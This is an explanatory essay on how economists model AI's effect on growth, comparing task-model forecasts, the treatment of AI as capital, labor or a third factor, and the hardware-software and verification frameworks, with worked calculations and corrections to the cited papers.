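In 2024 two sets of economists used the task model to forecast how much AI would raise productivity over ten years, and their forecasts differed by a factor of ten. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first released in 2024) used a version of Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the theorem implies that when a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage cost saving times the task's share of GDP. For instance, a 10 percent saving on tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP raises TFP by 0.5 percent.

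Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with different inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two forecasts side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Labor costs saved on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
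| Labor's share of the tasks' value | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Acemoglu's result is small because he multiplies four fractions. The first two limit AI's effect within ten years to tasks that make up 4.6 percent of the economy. AI saves 27 percent of labor costs on those tasks, but labor accounts for only a little over half of their value, so the overall saving on them is about 14 percent. Across the whole economy, that comes to roughly 0.66 percent.

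The forecasts differ most in how much of the economy AI could affect. Studies that examined jobs task by task found an exposed share of just under 20 percent. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study of the abilities that jobs require, which found about 60 percent for the United States. This is the least reliable of their changes, because the study measured shares of tasks and they had to assume that shares of GDP would be similar.

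Aghion and Bunel's second change is much easier to defend. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of where computer vision would pay for itself at the prices of the time. Keeping that figure for ten years means assuming that AI won't get any cheaper. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent. The fall in token prices that Bontadini and colleagues measured suggests that 22 percent was not too optimistic.

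Acemoglu estimated the savings on each task by averaging two experiments, one with customer-service staff and one with professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers gained 56 percent, and used a higher figure for customer service because the gains there had grown over the first few months. All three experiments measured people working with an AI assistant, so they don't show how much a company saves when an agent does the whole job.

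Aghion and Bunel made a second forecast by analogy. Annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI matches the electricity wave in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it matches the digital wave in the United States around 2000. Factories took about thirty years to gain much from electricity because they first had to replace the central drive shaft with separate motors and rearrange their machines. The analogy is useful for thinking about delays, but the forecast is rather circular because it assumes that AI will matter as much as electricity or computers did.

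Both papers leave out AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel note that this may make their task-based estimate a lower bound, although weak competition among AI suppliers could make it too high. The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* fairly criticizes Acemoglu for promising an account of AI's whole effect on the economy and then excluding the most important channels. Neither forecast depends on calling AI capital, because the formula requires only that AI reduce costs.

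Economists now use the two papers more as reference points than as current predictions. The MIT Stone Center's page, last modified in November 2026, calls both papers influential but invites readers to enter their own numbers, and it shows the papers' estimates next to newer scenarios by Korinek, Jones and three colleagues. Aghion and Bunel have restated their estimates in a later op-ed. *AI Economics* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's Economic Index, which is based on records of how people use Claude, that the gain is 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. That figure could well be too high for the economy as a whole, because people tend to give an AI the tasks it does well.

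Some leading economists still expect small effects at first, for a different reason. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a recent essay in which Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects modest growth effects because of the bottlenecks. Evidence that AI is improving fast therefore counts against Acemoglu's inputs much more than against Jones's argument.

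### Owned like a machine

A simpler argument for counting AI as capital rests only on who owns it. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace people in both mental and physical work. Firms would own AGI and decide what it does. It would depreciate and need upkeep, and nobody would pay it a wage. By this argument, even an AI that matches people at everything is capital, because greater ability changes none of those facts.

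As a point about property and income this is correct. But Stiefenhofer goes on to conclude that human wages will fall to zero, and his equation doesn't support that. He adds AGI to ordinary capital:

Y = A × (K + K_AGI)^α × L^β

If α is 0.4, β is 0.6, and AGI increases total capital tenfold, each worker has ten times as much equipment. Wages then rise to about 2.5 times their old level, assuming firms pay workers the value of what the last one adds. If half the workers then leave, wages rise by another third. Stiefenhofer gets wages of zero only by separately assuming that firms replace all workers because AGI does not have to be paid. Firms would still have to pay for chips and electricity, though, and would compare that cost with the wage for each task.

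If he had added AGI to labor instead, so that the equation contained (L + L_AGI)^0.6, a tenfold increase in that total would cut the human wage by 60 percent, with ordinary capital unchanged. Wages move in opposite directions because the first equation treats AGI as a perfect substitute for other machines, while the second treats it as a perfect substitute for people. Firms would own the AGI and pay it nothing in both cases, so an economist can't use ownership to decide which assumption is closer to the truth.

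Better AI can raise or lower wages even when AI is treated only as capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, which gives AI its own capital stock, finds that better AI raises wages if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is below a certain threshold and lowers them if it is above. The paper places the real economy below the threshold and calls the alternative empirically implausible. But the evidence for that comes from past technology, and in the task model the elasticity isn't a fixed property of the economy. Jones and Tonetti note that when the relative cost of capital and labor changes, firms also change which tasks they give to machines. Workers can therefore be easier to replace than they appear to be when the set of automated tasks is held fixed.

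## AI agents as an addition to the labor force

Some economists and AI researchers start from the extreme case, in which AI can do any job a person can, and count that AI as part of the workforce instead of the capital stock. They add human work and AI work, both measured in units of what one human worker does, and call the sum "effective labor". If 165 million Americans work and AI does the work of another 100 million people, effective labor is 265 million.

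### An immigrant that factories can build

The case for adding AI to labor rests on a comparison with immigration. Firms often need decades to profit from a new machine, because people have to redesign their work around it, as they did with electric motors. An educated, enterprising immigrant looks for a job or starts a business and may be working within weeks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects AGI to enter the economy as such immigrants do. By AGI he means AI that can found and run companies, do research, learn new skills and operate robots remotely. Today's agents only partly fit that description.

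Unlike immigrants, AI workers can come off a production line. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that investment could then multiply labor as it multiplies machines. (Both researchers were at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI.)

Byrnes thinks the words "labor" and "capital" make this hard for economists to see, because "capital" suggests something like an injection-molding machine, which never starts a rival firm, and "labor" suggests something that isn't manufactured. Two economists who replied to him agreed, and one, a professor, said colleagues tacitly assume AI will always be a tool that people use. Other readers thought economists simply expect less capable AI.

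The skeptical readers' objection has merit, because AI is capital in the task model and explosive growth is still possible. Calling AI capital or labor may well affect which cases economists model, but it doesn't determine what they conclude.

### Does the market for AI workers have an equilibrium?

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Byrnes argues that two well-supported economic principles contradict each other when applied to AGI. The first is economists' rejection of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is only so much work to go around. When a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new things worth doing and demand for labor catches up, which implies that AI workers would stay expensive. The second principle, based on experience curves, is that when demand for a manufactured product rises, producers expand, learn and cut costs,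 making the product cheaper. If AI workers follow this pattern, their price would fall as demand for them grew.

Byrnes compares this with the market for socks. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, the price would jump, manufacturers would build more factories, and the price would fall back to about where it started. The market for AGI would not stabilize in this way, because each new batch of AI workers would find additional profitable projects, which would need more AI workers. Supply and demand would both keep rising until solar cells and factories covered the Earth. Byrnes therefore expects growth far above 100 percent a year, and says that economists who find this absurd have to give up one of the two principles.

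Several commenters objected to Byrnes's claim that the market has no equilibrium. A market is in equilibrium at any moment when buyers want as much as sellers offer at the going price, and economists often study equilibria in which everything keeps growing. One commenter asked what units Byrnes was measuring the price in. The units matter because a chip's price can be high compared with the cost of making it and still be a shrinking fraction of a booming economy. Another commenter imagined a future in which human pay collapses relative to computing power but most goods get cheaper even faster, so people live well. Byrnes broadly agreed, as long as people still own capital and the law still protects them.

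The commenters are right about the term, but Byrnes's main point holds because the number of AI workers can keep growing without levelling off even when their price is in equilibrium. How fast it grows depends on what an AI worker costs and how much people save. Byrnes guesses in a footnote that running a superhuman AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour, but he gives no savings rate.

### A hundred million extra workers

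Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft, calculates how fast an economy with AI workers might grow. Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, starts with 100 million human-equivalent AIs, all in the United States, and lets them double every year. He uses the standard production function with an exponent of 2/3 on labor:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Cunningham writes that if effective labor doubles each year, GDP will rise by a third each year. It would actually rise by 59 percent, because 2^(2/3) is about 1.59, even if capital didn't grow at all. (He may have used capital's exponent by mistake.)

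He also makes an error in the other direction. Effective labor doesn't double in the first year, because the human part of it stays the same size. With the 165 million American workers that Erdil and Besiroglu assume, growth starts lower and climbs:

| Year | AI workers | AI and human workers | Growth in effective labor | Growth in GDP if capital is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 million | 265 million | | |
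| 1 | 200 million | 365 million | 38% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 million | 565 million | 55% | 34% |
| 3 | 800 million | 965 million | 71% | 43% |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion | 91% | 54% |
| Long run | | | 100% | 59% |

Cunningham adds that capital would grow too, so GDP would "pretty soon" be roughly doubling every year. In this equation GDP can double every year only if capital does as well, and capital would grow slowly at first. The US capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output. If people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, capital grows only about 3 percent in the first year. GDP growth then reaches about 63 percent in the fifth year and 90 percent in the tenth. These rates would still be far faster than any in economic history, and the calculation leaves out the faster technological progress that Cunningham expects from having so many more researchers.

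The calculation also leaves out the cost of the AIs. If each cost $15,000, the 1.6 billion added in the fifth year would cost $24 trillion, more than the entire US GDP of 2019. A more complete model has to count the cost of AI workers against the economy's output.

### When savings buy workers as well as machines

Erdil and Besiroglu's model does this. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

where L includes both human and AI workers and α is labor's exponent. People save a fraction s of output and spend it on two things, AI workers at a cost of c dollars each and ordinary machines. A fraction δ of both wears out every year.

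In the long run AI workers vastly outnumber people, so the human part of L drops out. The AI workforce is then worth c × L dollars. Adding the machines gives total wealth, W = c × L + K. With these exponents, the economy produces the most when a fraction α of its wealth is in AI workers and the rest is in machines. So L = αW/c and K = (1−α)W, and putting both into the production function gives

Y = A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) × c^(−α) × W

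Output is therefore proportional to wealth. Each year people add s × Y to wealth and lose δ × W, so wealth and output both grow at the rate

g = s × A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) × c^(−α) − δ

This is the same kind of equation as the A × K that the task model reaches once machines do everything. Calling all of W "capital" would not change the growth rate. Growth is fast because the model assumes that AI can be bought and fully replaces people.

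The formula matches the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix. They write the α terms as a longer expression, but it simplifies exactly to α^α × (1−α)^(1−α), which is 0.54 when α is 0.7. They calculate A from US figures for 2019 ($20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital) and get about 2,337. That leaves

g ≈ 1,262 × s / c^0.7 − δ

Erdil and Besiroglu set c at about $15,000, based on the 2023 price of computing and an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. If people save 20 percent of output, growth is then about 30 percent a year before depreciation, which is their threshold for "explosive" growth.

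A tenfold fall in c multiplies the first term by 10^0.7, or about 5. Depreciation stays the same, so the growth rate itself can change by much more than that:

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth with no depreciation | Growth with 10% depreciation | Growth with 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | −4% | −24% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| $1,500 | 151% | 141% | 121% |

These rates compound continuously, so 151 percent means output grows to about 4.5 times its size in a year. A negative rate means savings are too small to replace all the AI workers that wear out. Their number would level off, and the human workers that the formula ignores would still matter.

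Erdil and Besiroglu get 30 percent growth by treating depreciation as negligible, which seems too optimistic. Their own cost estimate assumes a chip runs for three years, so about a third of the AI workforce would wear out each year. They acknowledge that with depreciation of about 30 percent, people would have to save 40 percent of output to keep growth explosive. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but the United States has not come close in recent decades.

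Robots would raise c as well. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 but leave them out of the calculation. If every AI worker needed one, c would be $115,000 and growth before depreciation would fall to about 7 percent. Many jobs need no robot, so the true effect would be smaller. The brain estimate is also very uncertain. A figure ten times higher, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible, would put the economy in the top row of the table, and they concede that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices.

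Falling prices, however, are the best reason to take the model seriously. Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware costs to halve every 2.5 years, which would cut c tenfold in about eight years. With software improvements included, the cost of AI has fallen much faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page puts the decline at a factor of 13 per year since 2023. At that rate, c could fall tenfold in about a year.

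But both studies track the price of tasks that AI can already do. Nobody yet sells an AI that can do every human job, so it has no price. The first might cost far more than $15,000, and a rush to buy chips could raise the price of computing, an effect that Erdil and Besiroglu leave out. They also sometimes describe c as the cost of running an AI, although their equations treat it as a purchase price that already includes electricity.

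The model helps with Byrnes's puzzle. With c at $15,000, each AI worker earns its owner about $23,000 a year before depreciation. That price stays the same while the number of AI workers keeps growing, so the market has an equilibrium price but no equilibrium quantity. AI workers earn more than they cost to replace because savings limit how quickly anyone can build more of them. A person doing the same work would also earn about $23,000. Restrepo (2025) similarly finds in *We Won't be Missed* that wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replace human work.

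Erdil and Besiroglu discuss another objection to their model. Doubling a country's population normally doubles its output but leaves the average person no richer. AI workers don't eat or rent apartments, so if they doubled output, existing people would each have to consume twice as much, which may be hard without better products. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but reply that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times without any new technology.

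### How many people is an AI worth?

All these calculations depend on how many human workers one AI is assumed to equal. Cunningham in effect counts one AI chip as one worker, since his 100 million AIs are roughly the number of chips he expects to exist in 2030, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Evidence on whether that is reasonable varies enormously.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for GPT-5 to produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. It converts these tokens into workers in two ways. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI could produce as many tokens as 80 million people. Alternatively, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so OpenAI's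 daily tokens could do the work of between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

If Epoch AI had compared the same chips with the computing power of the brain, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, it would have found only about 100,000 workers. An H100 is therefore worth about 15 people by Epoch AI's method and a fifth of a person by the brain comparison. Cunningham's 100 million chips could then equal from about 20 million workers, which would add 12 percent to the US workforce, to 1.5 billion, which would make it ten times as large.

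It is also uncertain which resource will limit the number of agents. An October 2026 report from Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory instead of processing speed, and finds that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the leading models, or billions on efficient open models. An agent that never stops also works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. But a million copies of one researcher may do much less than a million times the work, and another Epoch AI report argues that progress may depend on how well the copies' work can be divided and the results combined.

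A more basic difficulty is that AI is much better at some tasks than others, so the exchange rate differs from task to task. For example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person's thinking time would suggest. There is no rate for tasks that AI can't do, and Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that AI can do.

Adding AI workers to human ones makes sense only if AI can do practically the whole job, and until then the task model is the better tool. Suppose an accountant spends half the day on invoices and half negotiating with suppliers, and an agent does invoices 20 times as fast but can't negotiate. Averaged over the two halves of the job, the agent counts as ten accountants. But a firm with unlimited copies of it still needs people to negotiate, so each accountant can handle at most twice as many accounts. This matches the task model, in which unlimited machines that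 did half the tasks only doubled output.

Today's agents are still some way from that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that in November 2026 the institute tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. But agents do replace people for some tasks. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor.

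Statisticians could measure AI work by the time a person would have needed to do it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* takes a similar approach. By May 2026, about 81 percent of the individual users in its sample had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least one job that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than 30 minutes. The drawback of this measure is that people ask a cheap agent for things they would never have paid a person to do.

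The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights groups of workers by their pay, which suggests weighting AI work by its price. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging by an engineer costs $50 to $100 and that the same work by GPT-5 costs $1 to $10, so the agent's work would usually count as about a tenth of an hour. This weight is right if firms already use agents for every task worth more than the agent's price, but too low if they are still working out what to use agents for.

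### Slow adoption, regulation and the taste for human service

In his draft, Cunningham replies to seven objections. He rules out bottlenecks by definition, because if there were a task that only people could do, AGI would not have arrived.

When he was at OpenAI, he used to object that companies can already hire people online from all over the world but do so for only a small part of what they need, so making that labor free might not change much. He now thinks the difference is one of quality, because many well-paid people do their whole job online. This answer is a little too simple. Companies may avoid hiring strangers online partly because it is hard to explain the work to them and check the results, and they face the same trouble with agents.

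Slow adoption is a more serious objection, but it delays the boom by a few years without preventing it. Cunningham supposes that actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap to potential output each year, so closing half the gap would take 20 years. If potential output doubles annually, actual output still nearly triples in five years, because the gap becomes so large. If potential output instead follows the slower path worked out above, where the number of people doesn't grow and capital takes time to build up, actual output rises about 55 percent in five years and then accelerates.

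This result depends on adoption speeding up as the gap grows. That might happen if AI workers can set up new businesses without waiting for existing firms to reorganize. If people still have to approve and supervise each change, the number of changes they can handle in a year could limit adoption, and a larger gap would then do little to speed it up.

Cunningham argues that regulation would have to hold back more output every year, and that the rewards for evading it would become enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the example of England, which banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers got both out, and England repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely (a 10 to 33 percent chance) to block explosive growth.

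Their example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but many limits on AI would apply at home. A law requiring human supervision in hospitals or courtrooms, which Erdil and Besiroglu also mention, is easier to enforce than a ban on smuggling because hospitals and courts operate openly. It would keep some tasks for people however capable AI became.

People may also prefer other people as teachers, therapists or chess players. Cunningham replies that for 200 years consumers have replaced local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings. He adds that even if the preference lasts, the output of everything else would still double every year, though he accepts that the preference could affect how much income goes to workers. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a fuller study of the question, notes that in every standard model labor's share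 of income falls toward zero once automation goes far enough.

Cunningham's reply about output doesn't support annual doubling of GDP, because Baumol's cost disease would make the abundant goods count for less and less in GDP growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far GDP could rise before this stops it. If people insist on human providers for a quarter of what they consume, and other goods are poor substitutes (an elasticity of one-third), GDP can rise about eightfold. If they insist on human providers for only a tenth, it can rise 32-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider even these cases pessimistic and think the effect is very unlikely to block explosive growth. But an eightfold rise is only three doublings, and it averages 30 percent a year only if it happens within eight years.

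## AI as a third factor, and other ways to divide the factors

An AI agent can be too narrow to fit well under labor, like one that can process invoices but can't negotiate, or too flexible to fit well under capital, like one that can switch from invoices to writing software. Some economists have therefore proposed a third factor for AI. Others would redefine the factors so that human and machine work of the same kind belongs to the same factor.

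### Digital labor

Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, propose "digital labor", meaning AI's autonomous ability to do cognitive work, as the third factor. All three worked at Microsoft, which sells AI agents to businesses, and much of the paper is advice for business leaders. They expect digital labor to raise current output and speed up research, but they describe these effects only in words, without a production function.

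They base their case on five properties that they think set digital labor apart. They mostly compare AI with physical capital, such as a lathe. But statisticians already count software as capital, so ordinary software is the more useful comparison.

Payroll software is as intangible as an AI model, and Farach and colleagues count intangible software as capital in their own table. They also describe such capital as non-rivalrous, meaning that one more user leaves no less for the others, so neither intangibility nor scalability is new with AI. They write that an AI agent can handle 1,000 queries as easily as one, but every answer uses compute. Payroll software fits that description better, because each extra employee adds very little computing.

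They call self-improvement perhaps the most novel property and quote the economist Robert Hall's remark that "a lathe never sharpens itself". But spam filters have learned from their users for decades, and a developer that retrains a model on customers' feedback has to pay for chips and staff, as it would for a new version of any program. Agents that kept learning from their own work at no extra cost would be a much better example of self-improvement.

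AI models lose value unusually fast, but capital already covers assets with very different lifespans. *Hardware and software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) uses depreciation rates ranging from 2.6 percent a year for buildings to 31.5 percent for computers, and growth accountants could give AI models an even higher rate. Farach and colleagues add that a model gets worse as its data go out of date, but tax software also gets worse whenever the law changes.

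The last property is that AI replaces people in some tasks and helps them in others. Ordinary software does this too, and economists disagree about which effect is larger. Using data on Korean firms, Sangmin Aum and Yongseok Shin estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.6 between software and labor, which makes the two substitutes, and 0.6 between equipment and labor. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates are all below one.

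So AI differs from ordinary software mainly in degree. The largest difference is probably the range of work one agent can do, which Farach and colleagues mention but don't list among the five.

Unusual properties are also too common to justify treating an input as a separate factor. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) argues that data should be a factor too, and writes output as f(K, L, D, A), where D is data. Its reasons are that many producers can use the same data at once, that data's value depends on context, and that data can go stale or become contaminated. Growiec and colleagues leave data out of their equation because they assume it will be too cheap and abundant to limit production. Whether an input could limit production is a better test, because an input needs its own symbol only if a shortage or glut of it would change the forecast.

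### The precedent of human capital

Farach and colleagues also appeal to history. In the mid-twentieth century, economists such as Gary Becker and Theodore Schultz argued that education and skills were a kind of capital, an idea that met resistance before most economists accepted it. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, then added human capital to Solow's model:

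Y = K^α × H^β × (A × L)^(1−α−β)

H is the stock of human capital, which a country builds up by spending part of its output on education. The model explained about 80 percent of the differences in income per person between countries.

The addition was useful because they had data for it. They used secondary-school enrollment as a proxy for investment in human capital. Enrollment varied widely between countries, and the figures came from school records, separately from the incomes the model was meant to explain.

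The result has critics. Klenow and Rodriguez-Clare, in *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics*, asked whether enthusiasm for such models had gone too far. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that the model implies teachers in rich countries are 50 times as good at imparting human capital as teachers in poor ones. But economists had numbers they could use to debate the result.

The precedent of human capital is also weaker support for a third factor than it seems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts education within labor, by giving better-educated workers more weight. Equitable Growth points out that Solow's model also fits quite well if capital's exponent is a half or more, which amounts to defining capital more broadly. Economists could therefore learn from human capital without agreeing on how to classify it, as long as they measured it.

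AI has no equivalent of the enrollment figures yet. Agents have been in wide use for only a few years, and AI models' answers changed much more between 2023 and 2026 than an hour of schooling did between 1960 and 1985.

A separate variable can still be useful in theory. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, now calls AI "agent capital" instead of digital labor, but keeps it separate from both K and L because it has a different job in the model. It reduces c, the fraction of a manager's time that each worker takes up:

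c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γ × K_A)

Here c₀ is the fraction without AI, K_A is the stock of agent capital, γ is how strongly it saves time, and f is the fraction needed for decisions that AI can't take over. Suppose each worker takes up 10 percent of a manager's time, including 2 percentage points for such decisions. The manager can then supervise 10 people without AI and at most 50 with it. If f were zero, there would be no limit. Farach could not simply add agents to L, because an extra worker would take up more of the manager's time, while agent capital saves it. Farach acknowledges that the values of f are assumptions, and no one knows what they are in real firms.

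### Hardware and software

Growiec and colleagues drop the division between capital and labor. They start from physics, on the principle that producing anything requires both a physical action and instructions for it. They call whatever performs the action "hardware" and whatever supplies the instructions "software". A baker's arms and an oven are both hardware, while the baker's knowledge and a computer program that controls the oven are both software. Their production function is

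Output = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of workers |
| ζ | Physical work per worker, in the same units as machine work |
| K | Physical capital, including chips and robots |
| A | Technological knowledge, the stock of known methods |
| h | Average skill of workers |
| χ | Share of physical capital that is compute |
| ψ | Skill of the algorithms |

The part before the comma is hardware, and the part after it is software. K appears in both because chips are physical machines and also determine how much digital software can run. A reader of Growiec's forum post *The Hardware-Software Framework* objected to calling software "disembodied", since every program has to run on something. The equation already accounts for this, because digital software is proportional to compute.

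The plus signs mean that people and machines are substitutes within hardware and within software. The result is the same whether a crane or a team of porters moves a given load, and whether a person or an AI writes a given set of instructions. Hardware and software are complements because output is zero if either is zero, just as recipes produce no bread without an oven.

To show what the chips change, a simplified example leaves out human physical work, sets A and ψ to one, and has people supply 10 units of instructions. The elasticity of substitution between hardware and software is one-half, so output is 1/(1/hardware + 1/software).

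| Physical capital (K) | Output with no chips | Output if a fifth of capital is chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 174 |

Without chips, output cannot exceed 10, because people supply all the instructions. Growiec and colleagues treat this ordinary model of capital and labor as a special case where machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. With chips, instructions increase along with machines, and output eventually grows in proportion to capital. Economists could get the same result from a task model, but the reason is easier to see here.

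### The fit to American data

To compare the framework with US data for 1968–2019, Growiec and colleagues had to divide both labor and capital. They used descriptions of nearly 1,000 occupations to split working hours into physical and cognitive work. They counted buildings entirely as hardware and intellectual property entirely as software, and they divided equipment according to who uses it, so equipment common in desk jobs counted as mostly software. By this method, digital software made up about 48 percent of US capital in 2019, which seems too high.

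They also had to drop the plus sign between human thinking and digital software. The elasticity of substitution between the two was only 0.36, which makes them complements, while machines and human muscle remained perfect substitutes. As in the task model, thinking and software can replace each other in a single step while other steps still need people. The elasticity between hardware and software was 0.83.

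These elasticities are not estimates in the usual sense. Growiec and colleagues chose them so that the model would roughly match average GDP growth, the labor share, and the extra pay for cognitive work. The model then divides annual growth as follows, in percentage points:

| Source of growth | Content of each job fixed | Content of each job changing |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking | 1.13 | 1.14 |
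| Digital software | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Physical capital | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Human physical work | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Unexplained | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GDP growth | 2.71 | 2.71 |

The last column uses West German data on how tasks within each job changed over time, on the assumption that American jobs changed in the same way. This adjustment raises software's contribution by 70 percent.

The unexplained part is tiny because of the assumptions. In the first version, Growiec and colleagues assume that technology improves 1.5 percent a year and count this improvement as part of both human thinking and digital software. The two have a combined weight of about 0.56, so assumed progress accounts for about 0.84 percentage points of annual growth. A conventional growth accountant would call that contribution TFP. Without it, human thinking and digital software would each contribute only about 0.5 points, less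 than physical capital. The exercise therefore shows that the framework can reproduce past growth, but not that it explains growth better than capital and labor do.

### Partial and full automation

The forecast depends on whether some essential tasks will always need a person. If they do, human thinking continues to limit growth, which stays near today's 2 to 3 percent a year, or slows if each discovery makes the next one harder.

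If AI can do every essential task, human thinking and software become substitutes, and compute replaces people as the bottleneck. Growiec and colleagues consider this case more likely. They predict that economic growth will rise to the growth rate of compute, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year, while labor's share of income falls toward zero. If AI is a perfect substitute for human thinking and markets are competitive, wages stay constant while output grows rapidly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same framework and also ties long-run growth under full automation to compute and robots.

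The figure of 20 to 30 percent comes from the history of computing, and the equation doesn't guarantee it. Compute grew that fast partly because it was a small part of the economy. Under full automation, people would have to pay for its growth out of their savings, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. If people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth of 20 to 30 percent requires each dollar of capital to produce $1.25 to $1.75 of output a year. In the United States it now produces about 29 cents. Cheaper chips would help a lot, but Growiec and colleagues expect chips to eventually improve more slowly because of physical limits.

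### Work that people can check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, keep capital and labor but divide labor by whether anyone can measure the work. Measurable work has a result that a test or metric can capture, such as code that has to pass a set of checks. Non-measurable work includes setting goals, handling unfamiliar situations, and judging results that no metric captures. Effective labor combines the two:

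effective labor = (non-measurable work)^(1−α) × (measurable work)^α

measurable work = human hours + s × agent work

The exponent α is the weight on measurable work, and s is the "verifiable share", which covers tasks where an agent costs less than a person and checking the result is also affordable. Checking costs more when mistakes take longer to appear. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, but an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Experienced people can often spot a problem sooner, but their time is more expensive.

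Suppose α is one-half and people supply 10 units of each kind of work, so effective labor is 10. Agents then offer another 100 units of measurable work. If people can check all of it, effective labor rises to 33, but if they can check only a fifth, it rises to 17.

In this model, the 80 units of unchecked work use up resources and add nothing to output. That is a strong assumption, because a correct invoice is useful even if nobody checks it, and firms don't check everything their employees do. Catalini and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that a company may profit from unchecked agents while the agents' mistakes hurt other people. They also expect there to be fewer good checkers, because people learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts, which agents are taking over.

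They claim that people's capacity to check work strictly caps the value agents can create, but their equation for effective labor contains no such cap. If s stays constant and the number of agents keeps doubling, effective labor eventually rises about 41 percent with each doubling, even if people do no more checking. A cap would require s to fall, so the forecast depends on how quickly checking gets cheaper.

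The model also shows that the labels matter little. Catalini and colleagues add agents to labor, but they make agent work proportional to compute, which they treat as a fixed fraction of capital.

### Can anyone measure a new factor?

The main objection to all these proposals is that a new factor helps growth accountants only if they can measure its quantity, price and income separately from everything else.

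If AI is treated as a third factor, its income is hard to separate from capital's because agents run on chips that already count as capital. Suppose a business pays $100 for an agent's work, and $60 of that covers the chips. If statisticians credit the new factor with the full $100, they have to take the chips out of capital to avoid counting them twice. If they credit it with $40, the new factor covers only the model and the cost of operating it.

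How a model divides the factors can make AI look very important or almost irrelevant. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, which Growiec co-wrote, counts chips and robots as physical capital and treats AI as a separate input with its own price. In its model, AI's share of income may rise at first but eventually falls toward zero, whether AI remains a tool, automates some tasks or automates them all. In the first two cases, income goes mostly to scarce human thinking and physical capital. In the last, it goes to the owners of chips and robots. A government that taxed only AI services would therefore eventually collect a negligible share of national income, even if AI ran the whole economy.

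Prices are unreliable too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that AI companies currently keep prices low to gain customers. If they doubled their prices and customers bought the same amount, AI's measured income would double even though AI did no more work. Statisticians could measure quantity by counting tokens or completed tasks, but they would still have to adjust for quality.

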